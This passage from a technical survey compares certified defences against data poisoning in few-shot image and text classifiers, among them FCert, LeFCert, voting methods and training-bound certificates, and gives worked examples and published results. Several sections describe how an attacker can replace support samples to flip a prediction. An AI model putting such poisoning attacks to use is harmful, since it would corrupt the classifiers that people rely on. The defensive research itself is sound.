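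The filter needs a reliable estimate of how honest data vary in every direction, and ten samples are too few to provide one. If honest data have variance 1 in each of $d$ directions, the largest variance in any direction among $N$ samples is about $(1 + \sqrt{d/N})^2$. For $d = 512$ and $N = 10$, that is 66, so honest data alone would trigger the filter. About 3,000 samples would bring it down to 2. The ten vectors also span so few directions that each one, honest or poisoned, is an extreme outlier in the direction that points to it.

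The proofs have the same problem. In one step of the 2016 paper, the share of honest points far out in some direction may exceed the expected share by at most $\varepsilon/(6d)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the contaminated share. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $d = 512$, a single stray point stays within this limit only if there are more than 30,000 samples.

*Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017) calls the sample sizes required by the original algorithms prohibitive and proves that much smaller ones suffice. But any method that guarantees an error of about $\varepsilon$ standard deviations needs more samples as the dimension $d$ grows, because even the mean of $N$ honest samples has an error of about $\sqrt{d/N}$. For $d = 512$, reaching an error of 0.1 takes about 51,000 samples. These guarantees also hold only with high probability, for honest data from a suitable distribution,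 whereas a certificate must hold for the particular ten photographs the user has.

| Estimator | Tolerated, $K=5$ | Tolerated, $K=10$ | Effect of dimension | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise median | 2 | 4 | Box radius grows with $\sqrt d$ | Yes |
| Coordinate-wise trimmed mean | $m$, at most 2 | $m$, at most 4 | Same | Yes |
| Geometric median | 2 | 4 | None in the factor $C_T$ | Yes |
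| Medoid | 2 | 4 | None in the factor | Yes, but loose |
| Median-of-means | 0 | 2 | None in the factor for the geometric version | Yes, for fewer altered samples |
| Krum | 1 | 3 | None in the factor | Yes, but loose |
| Spectral filtering | No guarantee | No guarantee | Sample size must grow with $d$ | No |

A certificate can still depend on dimension when its factor does not contain $d$, because the factor multiplies $r$, which grows with $\sqrt d$ if the variation in each coordinate stays the same.

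### Experiments with mislabelled support samples

Before FCert, *Few-shot Learning with Noisy Labels* (Liang, Rangrej and colleagues, 2022) tested robust prototypes on a milder problem, support sets in which some samples are mislabelled by accident. Its accuracies are now of historical interest because it used a small four-layer encoder and 84 by 84 pixel images, but it compared several estimators on the same frozen features.

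One was the geometric median, slightly smoothed to avoid division by zero. The smoothing means that Minsker's lemma does not apply to it exactly. Another gives each sample a weight based on its similarity to the other samples of its class. If $a_i$ is the average similarity of sample $i$ to the rest, the prototype is

$$p_c = \sum_{i=1}^{K} w_i\, z_i^c, \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{a_i/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{a_k/\tau}}$$

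A very large temperature $\tau$ makes all the weights equal and gives the mean. As $\tau$ approaches zero, all the weight goes to the sample most similar to the others, a form of the medoid.

Their third method, TraNFS, learns how to combine the samples. It feeds all the support vectors, along with one extra slot per class, into a transformer, a network in which each vector can draw information from the others. Learned markers indicate each vector's labelled class, and the output in a class's slot becomes its prototype. Liang and colleagues deliberately mislabelled some samples in the training tasks and trained the network to classify queries correctly, produce prototypes close to those of the correctly labelled samples alone, and identify the mislabelled ones.

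They tested three kinds of noise. In symmetric noise, the mislabelled samples come from random other classes in the task. In paired noise, all the mislabelled samples in a class come from the same other class. In outlier noise, the mislabelled samples come from outside the task. The table gives accuracy in per cent over 10,000 5-way 5-shot tasks on MiniImageNet. In the noisy columns, two of the five samples in each class are mislabelled.

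| Prototype | No noise | Symmetric | Paired | Outlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 68.3 | 51.4 | 47.8 | 57.1 |
| Geometric median | 68.5 | 51.9 | 48.8 | 57.9 |
| Cosine-similarity weights | 68.2 | 52.4 | 49.4 | 58.4 |
| TraNFS, three layers | 68.5 | 56.7 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Mean without the wrong samples | 68.2 | 62.6 | 62.6 | 62.6 |

The last row assumes that the wrong samples are known. It shows that losing two good samples lowers accuracy by 5.6 percentage points, and that the misleading effect of the two wrong ones lowers it by another 11.2 under symmetric noise. The geometric median recovers only about half a point of that second loss, while TraNFS recovers nearly half of it. A linear classifier did worse than the mean, with accuracy falling from 66.7% to 47.2%.

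The geometric median performs poorly even though it tolerates two false samples out of five, because its breakdown point only concerns samples that are very far away, and a mislabelled finch still has an ordinary feature vector. The geometric median is an average that weights each sample by the inverse of its distance from the result, and in many dimensions those distances are nearly equal. In the unit-length example, replacing two of five samples with samples of the rival class moves the mean 40% of the way towards the rival and the geometric median about 30%. The difference almost disappears if the encoder separates the classes poorly.

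With three samples per class and one of them wrong, the median reached 50.4% accuracy, against 48.8% for the mean. With ten per class and four wrong under symmetric noise, the median beat the mean by only 0.4 points, while TraNFS beat it by 5.1. In the ten-sample tests, a low temperature reduced accuracy even on clean data, from 73.7% for the mean to 71.1% for weights based on absolute distance with $\tau = 10$. With four samples wrong, those weights were 4.6 points worse than the mean. Prototypes that rely on one or two samples seem to lose too much accuracy.

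Much of TraNFS's success came from the artificial noise in its training. Without that noise, its accuracy under 40% symmetric noise was 52.9%, barely above that of the mean. The mean and the median did not benefit from the same training.

Random label noise does much less damage than a worst-case attacker. Liang and colleagues also tested symmetric noise with three of the five samples in every class mislabelled. The mean still classified 38.3% of queries correctly and TraNFS 42.6%, compared with 20% for guessing. No certified method can withstand an attacker who may replace three of the five samples in each class, but in this test no wrong class was allowed to tie with or outnumber the right one, so the errors partly cancelled. Every method did worse under paired noise, where the errors point the same way and cancel less. An attacker can do more damage still by choosing which samples to replace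 for a particular query and by crafting images instead of just mislabelling them.

A certificate covers accidental mislabelling as well as deliberate attacks, but good accuracy under label noise does not imply robustness to attacks. For example, an attacker who knows the parameters of TraNFS could optimise images so that its attention mechanism gives them high weight, and no proof limits their effect.

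Later work relies more on pretrained encoders and class names. *CRoF* (Deng, Han and colleagues, 2024) adapts CLIP, which can compare an image with a text description of each class, and uses this comparison to check support labels. If CLIP ranks the given label first for the image, the label keeps its full weight. If CLIP ranks it second or third, its weight drops to 0.80 or 0.72 before a final rescaling, and the remaining weight goes to CLIP's other top-ranked classes. CRoF discards the label if it ranks lower.

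Deng and colleagues tested this on UCF101, a set of 101 human actions, with ten samples per class and all mislabelled samples from a class given the same wrong label. With 60% of the labels wrong, CRoF raised the accuracy of Tip-Adapter-F, an existing way of adapting CLIP, from 40.1% to 61.5%. With 80% wrong, accuracy rose from 18.9% to 54.0%. These gains are large, but CLIP scored 61.4% on this task with no support samples. At such noise levels, CRoF seems to be recovering accuracy that CLIP already had, and with 80% of labels wrong, ignoring the support set would have given better results. Deng and colleagues also report 95.2% on MiniImageNet with 40% noise, against 56.7% for TraNFS, but the encoders and the number of classes differ, so this is weak evidence about which method handles noise better.

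Zhang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Few-shot Learning under Dual Noises*, return to weighted prototypes. They crop regions from the support images and give more weight to regions and images that resemble their own class and differ from the others. They then adapt the encoder with prototypes built from the images that look clean. This improved the accuracy of six existing methods by 2.7% to 6.6% on a benchmark polluted with images from unknown classes.

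Two papers address label noise by learning the text prompts that a vision-language model compares with images. *Noise-Aware Few-Shot Learning through Bi-directional Multi-View Prompt Alignment* (2026) matches prompts to parts of each image and corrects only the labels it identifies as wrong. *TecoPrompt* (2026) uses 16 samples per class and tests on seven datasets with deliberately corrupted labels and on Food101N, whose images and labels came from the web and contain naturally occurring errors. Food101N is a realistic test of careless labelling, but its errors were not chosen to defeat the classifier.

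## Certificates from majority votes and from bounding the training run

FCert and the robust prototypes combine all the support samples of a class into one distance or one vector, and limit how far a few altered samples can move it. Earlier certificates against poisoning came from majority votes. The user builds several classifiers from different samples and predicts the label with the most votes. If each altered sample can change only a few votes, a large enough lead proves that a few altered samples cannot change the predicted label. A newer approach keeps the usual training procedure and bounds every classifier it could produce from altered data.

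### Votes from separate parts of the support set

Levine and Feizi's method, Deep Partition Aggregation, splits the training set into non-overlapping parts and trains one voter on each. In the bird task, the user could make five parts, each with one photograph of every species. Each voter then labels the query with the species in the nearest of its five photographs.

An altered photograph belongs to only one part, so it can change only one vote. Let $s_a$ be the number of votes for the winning label and $s_b$ the number for the runner-up. At worst, each altered sample moves one vote from the winner to the runner-up, which cuts the lead by two. The label is safe as long as $s_a - T > s_b + T$, and so

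$$T^* = \left\lceil \frac{s_a - s_b}{2} \right\rceil - 1$$

A 5–0 vote has a certified poisoning size of 2, because two altered photographs can at most turn it into 3–2. A 4–1 vote has a certified size of 1, and a 3–2 vote has a certified size of 0. If the rule for breaking ties favours the winner, the lead in the formula grows by one, which changes the certified size only when the lead is even.

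Published accounts disagree about how many votes an altered sample can change. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, count two, while Lai and colleagues count one. The number depends on how the user assigns samples to parts. Levine and Feizi use a hash, a number computed from the sample's content, so altering an image may move it to another part and affect the voters for both parts. A 5–0 vote then tolerates only one altered image, and a 4–1 vote tolerates none. In few-shot learning, the user can instead assign samples by their place in the support set. The attacker has to fill every place, so each altered sample stays in its part and changes one vote.

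A hash has another drawback when samples are scarce. If it assigns five sparrow photographs to five parts at random, each part has a 33% chance of getting none, and a voter whose part has no sparrows cannot vote for that class.

Partition voting is weak against an attacker with a per-class budget, even if every part has one photograph of each species. Suppose all five voters label the query "sparrow", and the attacker may alter one photograph per species. In the first part, the attacker replaces the sparrow photograph with one of a car. In each of the other four parts, they replace the photograph of a non-sparrow species with a copy of the query, choosing a different species each time. All five voters then choose a species other than sparrow. In the same task, FCert can certify predictions against up to two altered photographs per species.

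### Votes from random subsamples and from neighbours

Jia, Cao and Gong (2021), in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, use voters whose training samples overlap. In bagging, each voter gets $M$ samples drawn at random, with replacement, from all $n$. If the attacker alters $T$ samples, a voter avoids all of them with probability $(1 - T/n)^M$. The attacker controls at most the votes of the others. Write $p_a$ and $p_b$ for the winner's and the runner-up's shares of the vote over all possible draws. For an attacker who replaces samples, $T^*$ is then the largest $T$ that satisfies

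$$p_a - p_b > 2\left[1 - \left(1 - \frac{T}{n}\right)^{M}\right]$$

Smaller subsamples reduce the right-hand side, but they also make each voter less accurate. With 25 samples and five draws per voter, a lead of 37 percentage points is enough to certify one altered sample, and 68 points is enough for two. But five random draws miss the sparrows in 33% of cases, so "sparrow" can get at most 67% of the votes. The other four species share at least 33%, so the runner-up gets at least 8%. The lead therefore cannot exceed 59 points, so bagging with these settings cannot certify two altered samples in the bird task.

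Five draws from 25 samples can produce almost ten million sequences, so the user estimates the vote shares from a random selection of voters. The certificate therefore holds with high probability rather than with certainty.

Nearest-neighbour classification needs no training. The $k$ support samples closest to the query vote for their own labels. Jia and colleagues showed that this method already comes with a certificate, because replacing one support sample changes at most one of the $k$ neighbours. If the attacker moves a neighbour away, the next-closest sample takes its place, and if they move an outsider close to the query, it replaces the farthest neighbour. The formula for $T^*$ is therefore the same as for a partition in which each altered sample changes one vote. The proof needs a fixed rule for breaking ties in distance, because a random choice could change the neighbours even without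 an attack.

With $k = 5$ in the bird task, a 5–0 vote requires all five photographs of the predicted species to be closer to the query than the other twenty. FCert certifies two altered samples per class under exactly this condition, while the neighbour vote certifies only two in total. In the worked example for FCert, the five nearest samples split 4–1 between the predicted class and the rival. The neighbour vote therefore certifies one altered sample, whereas FCert certified two in total. A per-class budget is again a problem for the neighbour vote, because placing one copy of the query in each of the other four species turns a 5–0 vote into a five-way tie.

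Jia and colleagues tested their certificate on much larger training sets. They also studied a variant that lets every sample within a fixed radius of the query vote and can certify several queries jointly. On MNIST's handwritten digits, with 1,000 training images altered, they report that this variant's certified accuracy was 22.9% higher than bagging's and 40.8% higher than partition voting's. On CIFAR-10, with 500 images altered, replacing raw pixels with CLIP features raised the certified accuracy of nearest neighbours by 43.0%, so a better encoder can improve a certificate as much as a better voting rule can.

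### What a vote count leaves out

Each voter contributes one label, however much closer the query is to that class. Suppose there are two classes, sparrows and finches, and each of five voters compares the query's distance to one sparrow with its distance to one finch.

| Voter | Distance to sparrow | Distance to finch | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 10.0 | Sparrow |
| 2 | 1.0 | 10.0 | Sparrow |
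| 3 | 1.0 | 10.0 | Sparrow |
| 4 | 5.0 | 4.9 | Finch |
| 5 | 5.0 | 4.9 | Finch |

Three voters favour the sparrow by 9.0 and two favour the finch by 0.1, but each vote counts equally. The result is 3–2, which cannot certify the label against even one altered sample. FCert compares the median distances, which are 1.0 for the sparrows and 10.0 for the finches. One altered sample could raise the sparrows' median to 5.0 or lower the finches' to 4.9. Neither would change the label, so FCert certifies it against one altered sample.

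In this example, FCert with the largest trim count does not use the size of the gaps either. It does better than voting because it first sorts the distances within each class, while each voter can use only whichever pair of photographs it received.

Partition voting can also give the larger certificate. Suppose the sparrows are at distances 1, 1, 1, 6 and 6 and the finches at 5, 5, 5, 7 and 7. If an attacker replaces one of the nearest sparrows with a car, the sparrows' median rises from 1 to 6, above the finches' 5, so FCert certifies nothing. A partition certifies one altered sample if at least four voters choose "sparrow". With random pairing, this happens in 70% of cases, because at least one of the two distant sparrows is often paired with a finch at distance 7.

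### FCert against the voting methods

Wang and colleagues compared FCert with all three voting methods on three image datasets: CUB200-2011 (bird photographs), CIFAR-FS (small pictures of everyday objects) and tieredImageNet (a subset of ImageNet). With each of two encoders, CLIP and DINOv2, they tested 5-way 5-shot, 10-way 10-shot and 15-way 15-shot tasks under both a total and a per-class budget. This gave 36 comparisons, each on 20 random tasks.

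They built the voters for bagging and partition voting as prototype classifiers, which need no training beyond computing an average. Bagging used 1,000 voters, each built from as many draws as there were classes, and partition voting split the support set into $K$ parts. Each voter in both methods therefore had one support sample per class on average. The nearest-neighbour method used $k = K$.

FCert had the highest accuracy under attack throughout. Wang and colleagues plot the certified accuracies as curves, without a table of values, so the size of its lead is hard to state.

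They attribute this result to the quality of the feature vectors, but that can only be part of the explanation, because every method in the comparison used the same vectors. The per-class tests favour FCert because a few alterations in each class can affect every voter. The settings may also have put the voting methods at a disadvantage. Bagging could not certify robustness to more than one altered sample in the 5-way 5-shot tasks. If the partition used a hash, as Wang and colleagues describe it, about a third of its voters had no sample of the query's class.

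The costs, measured on bird photographs with CLIP features, are easier to compare.

| Method | Preparing the support set (ms) | Classifying one query (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| FCert | 7.63 | 0.36 |
| Nearest neighbours | 8.89 | 0.39 |
| Partition voting | 10.13 | 0.41 |
| Bagging | 283.52 | 13.92 |

Bagging took about 39 times as long per query as FCert because it has to collect 1,000 votes. The other differences are too small to matter to most users.

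Wang and colleagues also tested classifiers without certificates under a per-class attack. Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network left the classifier about as vulnerable. Training the encoder along with the probe usually gave similar results, but accuracy was sometimes much lower because the encoder overfitted the few support samples.

Wang and colleagues drew their text tasks from a collection of about 18,000 newsgroup posts on 20 topics. Google's and OpenAI's services return feature vectors but no gradients, so for part of the per-class attack they put posts from another topic under the query's topic. FCert again outperformed the voting methods with both services and under both budgets. This suggests that its advantage does not depend on images, although one collection of posts is a narrow test.

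### The 2025 re-test

Lai and colleagues repeated the comparison, without bagging, as a baseline for their own method. They used CLIP under a total budget and tested each dataset on ten random 5-way 10-shot tasks with one query per class. Each dataset therefore had 50 queries, so a difference of 0.02 in the table corresponds to one query.

| Dataset | Method | Clean accuracy | Certified, $T=1$ | Certified, $T=3$ |
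|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-FS | Nearest neighbours | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| CIFAR-FS | Partition voting | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| CIFAR-FS | FCert | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| tieredImageNet | Nearest neighbours | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| tieredImageNet | Partition voting | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| tieredImageNet | FCert | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| CUB200-2011 | Nearest neighbours | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| CUB200-2011 | Partition voting | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.66 |
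| CUB200-2011 | FCert | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.66 |

FCert beats nearest neighbours everywhere, but its lead over partition voting is much less consistent than the 2024 tests suggest. At $T = 3$ it certifies six more queries than partition voting on CIFAR-FS, two more on tieredImageNet and the same number on the birds. At $T = 1$ it certifies one query fewer on CIFAR-FS and two fewer on the birds. With 50 queries, differences of one or two could easily be due to chance, and so could part of the gap of six. None of the three methods certifies any queries at $T = 5$, because a median of ten distances and a 10–0 vote each tolerate at most four altered samples.

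Lai and colleagues probably did not assign samples to voters by hash, because too many voters would then have lacked a sample of the right class for the partition figures to be this high. They presumably gave each voter one sample per class, which would also explain why partition voting did better here than in the earlier tests.

They also tested the methods on Cora and CiteSeer, two networks of scientific papers linked by citations, where the task is to sort papers by field. The encoder was GraphCLIP, which gives papers feature vectors based on their text and links. FCert had the lowest clean accuracy of the three methods on both networks. On Cora it scored 0.71, against 0.75 for partition voting and 0.74 for nearest neighbours. On CiteSeer it scored 0.53, against 0.65 for partition voting and 0.59 for nearest neighbours.

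FCert's certified accuracy fell more slowly than partition voting's as the number of altered samples grew. On Cora, FCert was ahead at one altered sample, with 0.65 against 0.57. On CiteSeer, it took the lead only at three, with 0.19 against 0.16. Clean accuracy was much lower than on the images, so these encoders seem to separate the classes less well, and FCert may lose its advantage when that happens. A user who expects only one altered sample, and whose classes overlap, has little reason to prefer FCert to a partition with one sample per class in each part.

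The voting methods also have a setting that trades accuracy for robustness, like the trim count in FCert. Lai and colleagues point out that splitting the data into more parts lets the vote tolerate more altered samples but leaves each voter with less data. In nearest-neighbour voting, a larger $k$ allows the winning class a bigger lead but includes samples farther from the query.

### How many samples a voter needs

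Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, propose a limit on what any defence can achieve. They conjecture that if even the best learning method needs $n$ clean samples to predict accurately, a training set of $N$ samples can tolerate at most $N/n$ altered ones, up to a constant factor. They prove this in several special cases but not in general.

Partition voting comes close to this limit. A user who knows the best learning method can split $N$ samples into $N/n$ parts of $n$ samples each. Each voter with clean data is then usually right, and the majority stays correct if the attacker corrupts somewhat less than half of the parts. If the conjecture is true, no other method can do better by more than a constant factor, so tolerating more poisoning requires voters that need less data. Wang, Levine and Feizi tried to reduce this need by changing only the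 augmentation of the voters' training images, for example by adding distorted copies. They report that this doubled the certified robustness of partition voting on CIFAR-10 and tripled it on a set of traffic signs, with no loss of accuracy.

A pretrained encoder can reduce $n$ far more than augmentation can. Suppose a user has 15 photographs of each species and a voter needs three per species to be accurate. There are then five voters, and the vote tolerates at most two altered photographs. If an encoder makes one photograph per species enough, there are 15 voters and the vote tolerates up to seven. This is consistent with the improvement Jia and colleagues saw when they used CLIP features with nearest neighbours.

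The conjecture gives little help in choosing the best few-shot method. If one sample per class is enough, then $n = C$ and $N/n = K$, so a 5-way 5-shot task should tolerate on the order of five altered samples. Partition voting and FCert both tolerate two in total. The argument with the swapped sparrows and finches rules out five but not three or four. The conjecture cannot settle whether either is possible, because it leaves a constant factor open.

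Partition votes also work for tasks with far more possible outputs than a handful of classes. Targeted Partition Aggregation, a method from 2026, applies them to text generation, where voters trained on separate parts of the data choose the next word or word fragment. It calculates how many samples an attacker must alter to produce one particular harmful output, rather than to change the output at all. Suppose 60 of 100 voters choose "read", 30 choose "open" and 10 choose "delete", and each altered sample changes one vote. The word is certain to stay the same for up to 14 altered samples, but an attacker needs at least 25 to change it to "delete". The second guarantee is more useful to someone who cares only about dangerous outputs. A whole sentence is certain to stay the same only for as many altered samples as its most closely contested word can withstand.

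### Bounding every classifier that training could produce

Voting methods replace one classifier with many. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) instead certifies a single classifier trained by gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the loss. For each weight, the method tracks an interval that contains every value the weight could have reached if the attacker had altered up to $n$ samples. After the last step, the user checks whether any combination of weights within the intervals would change the query's label.

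All the intervals start with zero width, because the attacker cannot change the initial weights. At each step, the method computes an upper and a lower bound on the gradient that each sample contributes, given the current intervals. An altered sample could contribute an arbitrarily large gradient, so the user has to clip every contribution to lie between $-\kappa$ and $\kappa$. For a batch of $b$ samples, the average gradient for weight $j$ is then at most

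$$\overline{\Delta}_j = \frac{1}{b}\left(\text{sum of the } b-n \text{ largest upper bounds} + n\kappa\right)$$

In this worst case, the attacker replaces the $n$ samples that have the lowest bounds with $n$ samples that each contribute $\kappa$. A matching formula gives the lower bound. The method then moves both ends of each interval by one training step and repeats the calculation.

The proof is valid but can be very loose. The formula lets the attacker remove different samples for different weights, although a real attacker must make one choice for all of them. The method also allows $n$ altered samples in every batch. Sosnin and colleagues say that useful guarantees often require large batches or few passes through the data, and that the usual loss function for more than two classes gives especially loose bounds. Speed is less of a problem, as the interval version typically adds less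 than a twofold overhead to ordinary training. The guarantee assumes that the initial weights, the order of the samples and settings such as the learning rate stay the same.

A linear probe can easily meet these assumptions by starting from zero weights and using the whole support set as one batch, so that the order does not matter. The user would have to clip the gradients and use plain gradient descent instead of Wang and colleagues' solver.

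The small number of samples is a bigger obstacle. Each step widens every interval by at least $2n\kappa/b$ times the learning rate, while the weight can move by at most $\kappa$ times the learning rate. The uncertainty on either side is therefore at least a fraction $n/b$ of the farthest the weight could have moved. This is 0.01% for one altered image in a batch of 10,000, but 4% for one in 25. The wider intervals loosen the gradient bounds at the next step. The errors also add up over the hundreds of features in each score, as they did for the box around a coordinate-wise median. Abstract Gradient Training can cover linear probing in principle, but it will probably certify very little with 25 samples.

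A simpler certificate for linear probing, which is not a published result for few-shot learning, bounds the final weights directly. Suppose the probe has no offsets, all feature vectors have length one, and training minimises the average cross-entropy loss over $N$ support samples plus $\lambda/2$ times the sum of the squared weights. Altering $T$ samples changes the gradient at the original solution by at most $2\sqrt2\,T/N$. The penalty on large weights then limits the shift of the whole set of weights to $2\sqrt2\,T/(\lambda N)$. The label is safe under a total budget of $T$ if

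$$(w_{\hat y} - w_c)^\top g(x) > \frac{4T}{\lambda N} \quad\text{for every } c \ne \hat y$$

In the earlier example with cosine similarities of 0.8 and 0.5, this bound certifies a heavily regularised probe against one altered sample in total with 15 samples per class, but none with five per class. The bound for the plain mean certified three in total with 15 per class, so a user who wants a certificate gains nothing by training a probe here.

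### Exact certification of small training runs

*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) avoids the loose intervals by writing the attacker's choices, every training step and the final predictions as one optimisation problem. Yes-or-no variables record which samples the attacker alters, and equations link each set of weights to the next. A solver searches for the most damaging attack while also computing an upper limit on the damage any attack can do. If the damage from the attack it finds equals the upper limit, the user has both the worst attack and an exact certificate. If the solver runs out of time first, the upper limit is still a valid but looser certificate.

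All their experiments used a single linear layer, with a limit of one hour per problem.

| Dataset | Training samples | Features | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 80 | 4 | Replace 8 samples |
| Halfmoons | 100 | 9 | Flip labels |
| Diabetes | 320 | 10 | Shift 50 numerical labels by up to 0.5 |

On Halfmoons, an artificial problem with two classes, the solver proved that it had found the worst attack only when the attacker could flip fewer than six labels. The older interval-based methods could not guarantee an accuracy above 0% in any of these experiments. Sosnin and colleagues attribute this to training sets smaller than those in earlier work, which suggests that the same methods would also give poor guarantees on a support set of 25.

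A few-shot linear probe has fewer samples than any of these problems but far more weights. With five classes and 512 features, it has 2,560 weights, and the optimisation problem needs a copy of each weight for every training step. The published formulation for classification also covers only two classes and a loss function that suits the solver. Nobody seems to have shown that exact certification works at this size when the attacker can replace samples freely.

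With so few samples, the user can try every combination of a few label flips. Sosnin and colleagues use this exhaustive search for up to about four flips. In the bird task, there are 4,900 ways to give one or two of the 25 photographs a wrong label. Training a probe took Wang and colleagues about 112 milliseconds, so training one for each case would take roughly nine minutes. If all these probes give the query the same label as the original probe, flipping one or two training labels could not have changed the prediction. The user can reuse the probes for every later query. The certificate does not cover an attacker who also changes the images.

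## Adding label text and limits on the size of changes

An attacker who alters the support samples cannot alter the class names, because the user supplies those separately. The names are useful evidence with CLIP because it has a second encoder for text, and its training gave pictures and their descriptions similar vectors. A user can therefore label a bird photograph without any support samples by finding the phrase, such as "a photo of a sparrow", whose vector is closest to the photograph's. This is called zero-shot classification.

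Lai and colleagues add this evidence to FCert in a method called LeFCert, which seems to have appeared only as a preprint, in October 2025. They also study an attacker who can make only small changes to each support sample.

### The combined score

Write $v_c$ for the text vector of class $c$. LeFCert sorts the cosine distances $d_i^c$ from the query to the support samples in ascending order, as FCert does. It also sorts the distances $e_i^c$ from the support samples to $v_c$, and it measures the distance $u^c$ from the query to $v_c$. The score of the class is

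$$R^c = \sum_{i=m+1}^{K-m} d_i^c + \lambda\, u^c \cdot \frac{1}{K-2m}\sum_{i=m+1}^{K-m} e_i^c$$

and the query gets the label of the class with the lowest score. The number $\lambda$ sets the weight of the text. With $\lambda = 0$, LeFCert gives the same labels as the method of Wang and colleagues. Lai and colleagues use $\lambda = 25$ for images and $\lambda = 0.7$ for citation networks.

They argue that the text deserves more weight when the support samples lie close to their class name. Their first version of the score does this by multiplying the query's similarity to the name by the support samples' average similarity to the name. They then replace similarities with distances, which reverses the effect, so $u^c$ in the formula above gets more weight when the support samples are farther from the name. A class whose support samples match its name poorly also gets a worse score for every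 query. For example, if $u^c$ is 0.70 and the average of the $e_i^c$ is 0.76 instead of 0.72, the score rises by 25 × 0.04 × 0.70 = 0.70.

The trim count also affects the balance between images and text, because the query distances are summed while the text distances are averaged. Relative to the average query distance, the text term has a weight of $\lambda/(K-2m)$. With $K = 10$ samples per class and $\lambda = 25$, the weight is 2.5 without trimming and 12.5 with $m = 4$. The largest trim count therefore gives the text the most weight, which may partly explain its good results in LeFCert.

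### Bounds for small and large budgets

Let $s_1 \le \dots \le s_K$ be either list of distances for a class, and write $\overline{W}_s(T)$ and $\underline{W}_s(T)$ for the highest and lowest trimmed sums that the attacker can reach by altering $T$ of its samples. For $T \le m$, these are the sums over FCert's shifted windows. Because cosine distances lie between 0 and 2, there are also bounds for $m < T \le K-m-1$:

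$$\overline{W}_s(T) = \sum_{i=m+1+T}^{K} s_i + 2(T-m), \qquad \underline{W}_s(T) = \sum_{i=1}^{K-m-T} s_i$$

At these budgets, trimming removes only $m$ of the false values and leaves $T - m$ in the sum. Each of these adds at most 2 to the upper bound and at least 0 to the lower bound. The bounds on the score are then

$$\overline{R}^c(T) = \overline{W}_d(T) + \frac{\lambda u^c}{K-2m}\,\overline{W}_e(T), \qquad \underline{R}^c(T) = \underline{W}_d(T) + \frac{\lambda u^c}{K-2m}\,\underline{W}_e(T)$$

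The theorem in the preprint's main text lists the distances in descending order, which would swap the upper and lower bounds, but the lemma in its appendix uses ascending order. LeFCert certifies a label under the same conditions as FCert, but with these bounds instead.

The earlier example with five samples per class, where FCert could certify only one altered sample per class, shows the effect of the text. Suppose that in both classes the samples are at distances 0.70, 0.71, 0.72, 0.73 and 0.74 from their class name. CLIP's image and text vectors tend to be about this far apart even when they match. Let the query be 0.70 from the name of the predicted class and 0.78 from that of the rival class. With $m = 2$ and $\lambda = 25$, the bounds are as follows.

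| Samples altered in the class | Highest score, predicted class | Lowest score, rival class |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 + 12.60 = 13.00 | 0.80 + 14.04 = 14.84 |
| 1 | 0.50 + 12.78 = 13.28 | 0.70 + 13.85 = 14.55 |
| 2 | 0.60 + 12.95 = 13.55 | 0.55 + 13.65 = 14.20 |

In each sum, the first number comes from the images and the second from the text. The text accounts for 1.44 of the 1.84 gap between the classes on clean data. An attacker who alters two samples per class can remove less than 1.44 from the gap, so LeFCert certifies this label against that attack.

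FCert's bounds are exact up to the trim count, but LeFCert's are not. LeFCert's proof treats the two sums separately, so it allows for an attacker who replaces one set of photographs to change the query distances and another to change the text distances. It also assumes that a false sample can take the most damaging value in both lists at once, which may be impossible for any real image.

The formulas for $T > m$ add little at the largest trim count. For odd $K$, $K - m - 1$ then equals $m$, so they cover no additional budgets. For even $K$ they cover one more, which is $T = 5$ for ten samples per class. If the attacker makes all five alterations in the rival class, one of the two remaining text distances in the lower bound becomes zero, which roughly halves the rival's text term. With $\lambda = 25$, LeFCert can then certify the label only if the query is about twice as far from the rival's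 name as from the predicted one. CLIP's text distances seem too similar to meet this condition.

### Results on images and citation networks

Lai and colleagues tested LeFCert in 5-way 10-shot tasks under a total budget.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy | Certified, $T=1$ | Certified, $T=3$ | Certified, $T=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-FS | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0 |
| tieredImageNet | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0 |
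| CUB200-2011 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0 |
| Cora | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0 |
| CiteSeer | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0 |

At $T = 3$ on the three image datasets, LeFCert certified 9 to 12 more of the 50 queries than FCert, a difference too large to attribute to chance. Its clean accuracy was higher than FCert's on CIFAR-FS and tieredImageNet, and the same on the bird photographs. On the citation networks, FCert had lower clean accuracy than partition voting. Adding label text made up for this, as LeFCert did slightly better than partition voting on Cora and equalled it on CiteSeer.

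They also ran a test on a single task per dataset, with 100 queries from each class. LeFCert's certified accuracy at $T = 4$ was 0.90 on CIFAR-FS, 0.71 on tieredImageNet, 0.24 on Cora and 0.15 on CiteSeer. On Cora, LeFCert lost most of its advantage over FCert. Both scored 0.61 at $T = 1$, and LeFCert was only six percentage points ahead at $T = 3$. All the queries in a task share one support set, so this test measures each task more precisely but covers only five classes per dataset.

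In other tests, the lead over FCert grew with the number of classes and the number of samples per class. The value of $\lambda$ made little difference as long as it was not close to zero. The method adds little computation, taking 2.13 seconds for ten tasks on CIFAR-FS, compared with 1.88 for FCert.

### Comparison with using the text alone

A zero-shot classifier does not use the support samples, so changing them cannot affect its predictions. Its certified accuracy therefore equals its clean accuracy at every budget, even if the attacker replaces all 50 samples. This makes it the natural baseline for a method that uses text, but Lai and colleagues compare LeFCert only with methods that do not use text. They call zero-shot performance "limited" without giving a figure.

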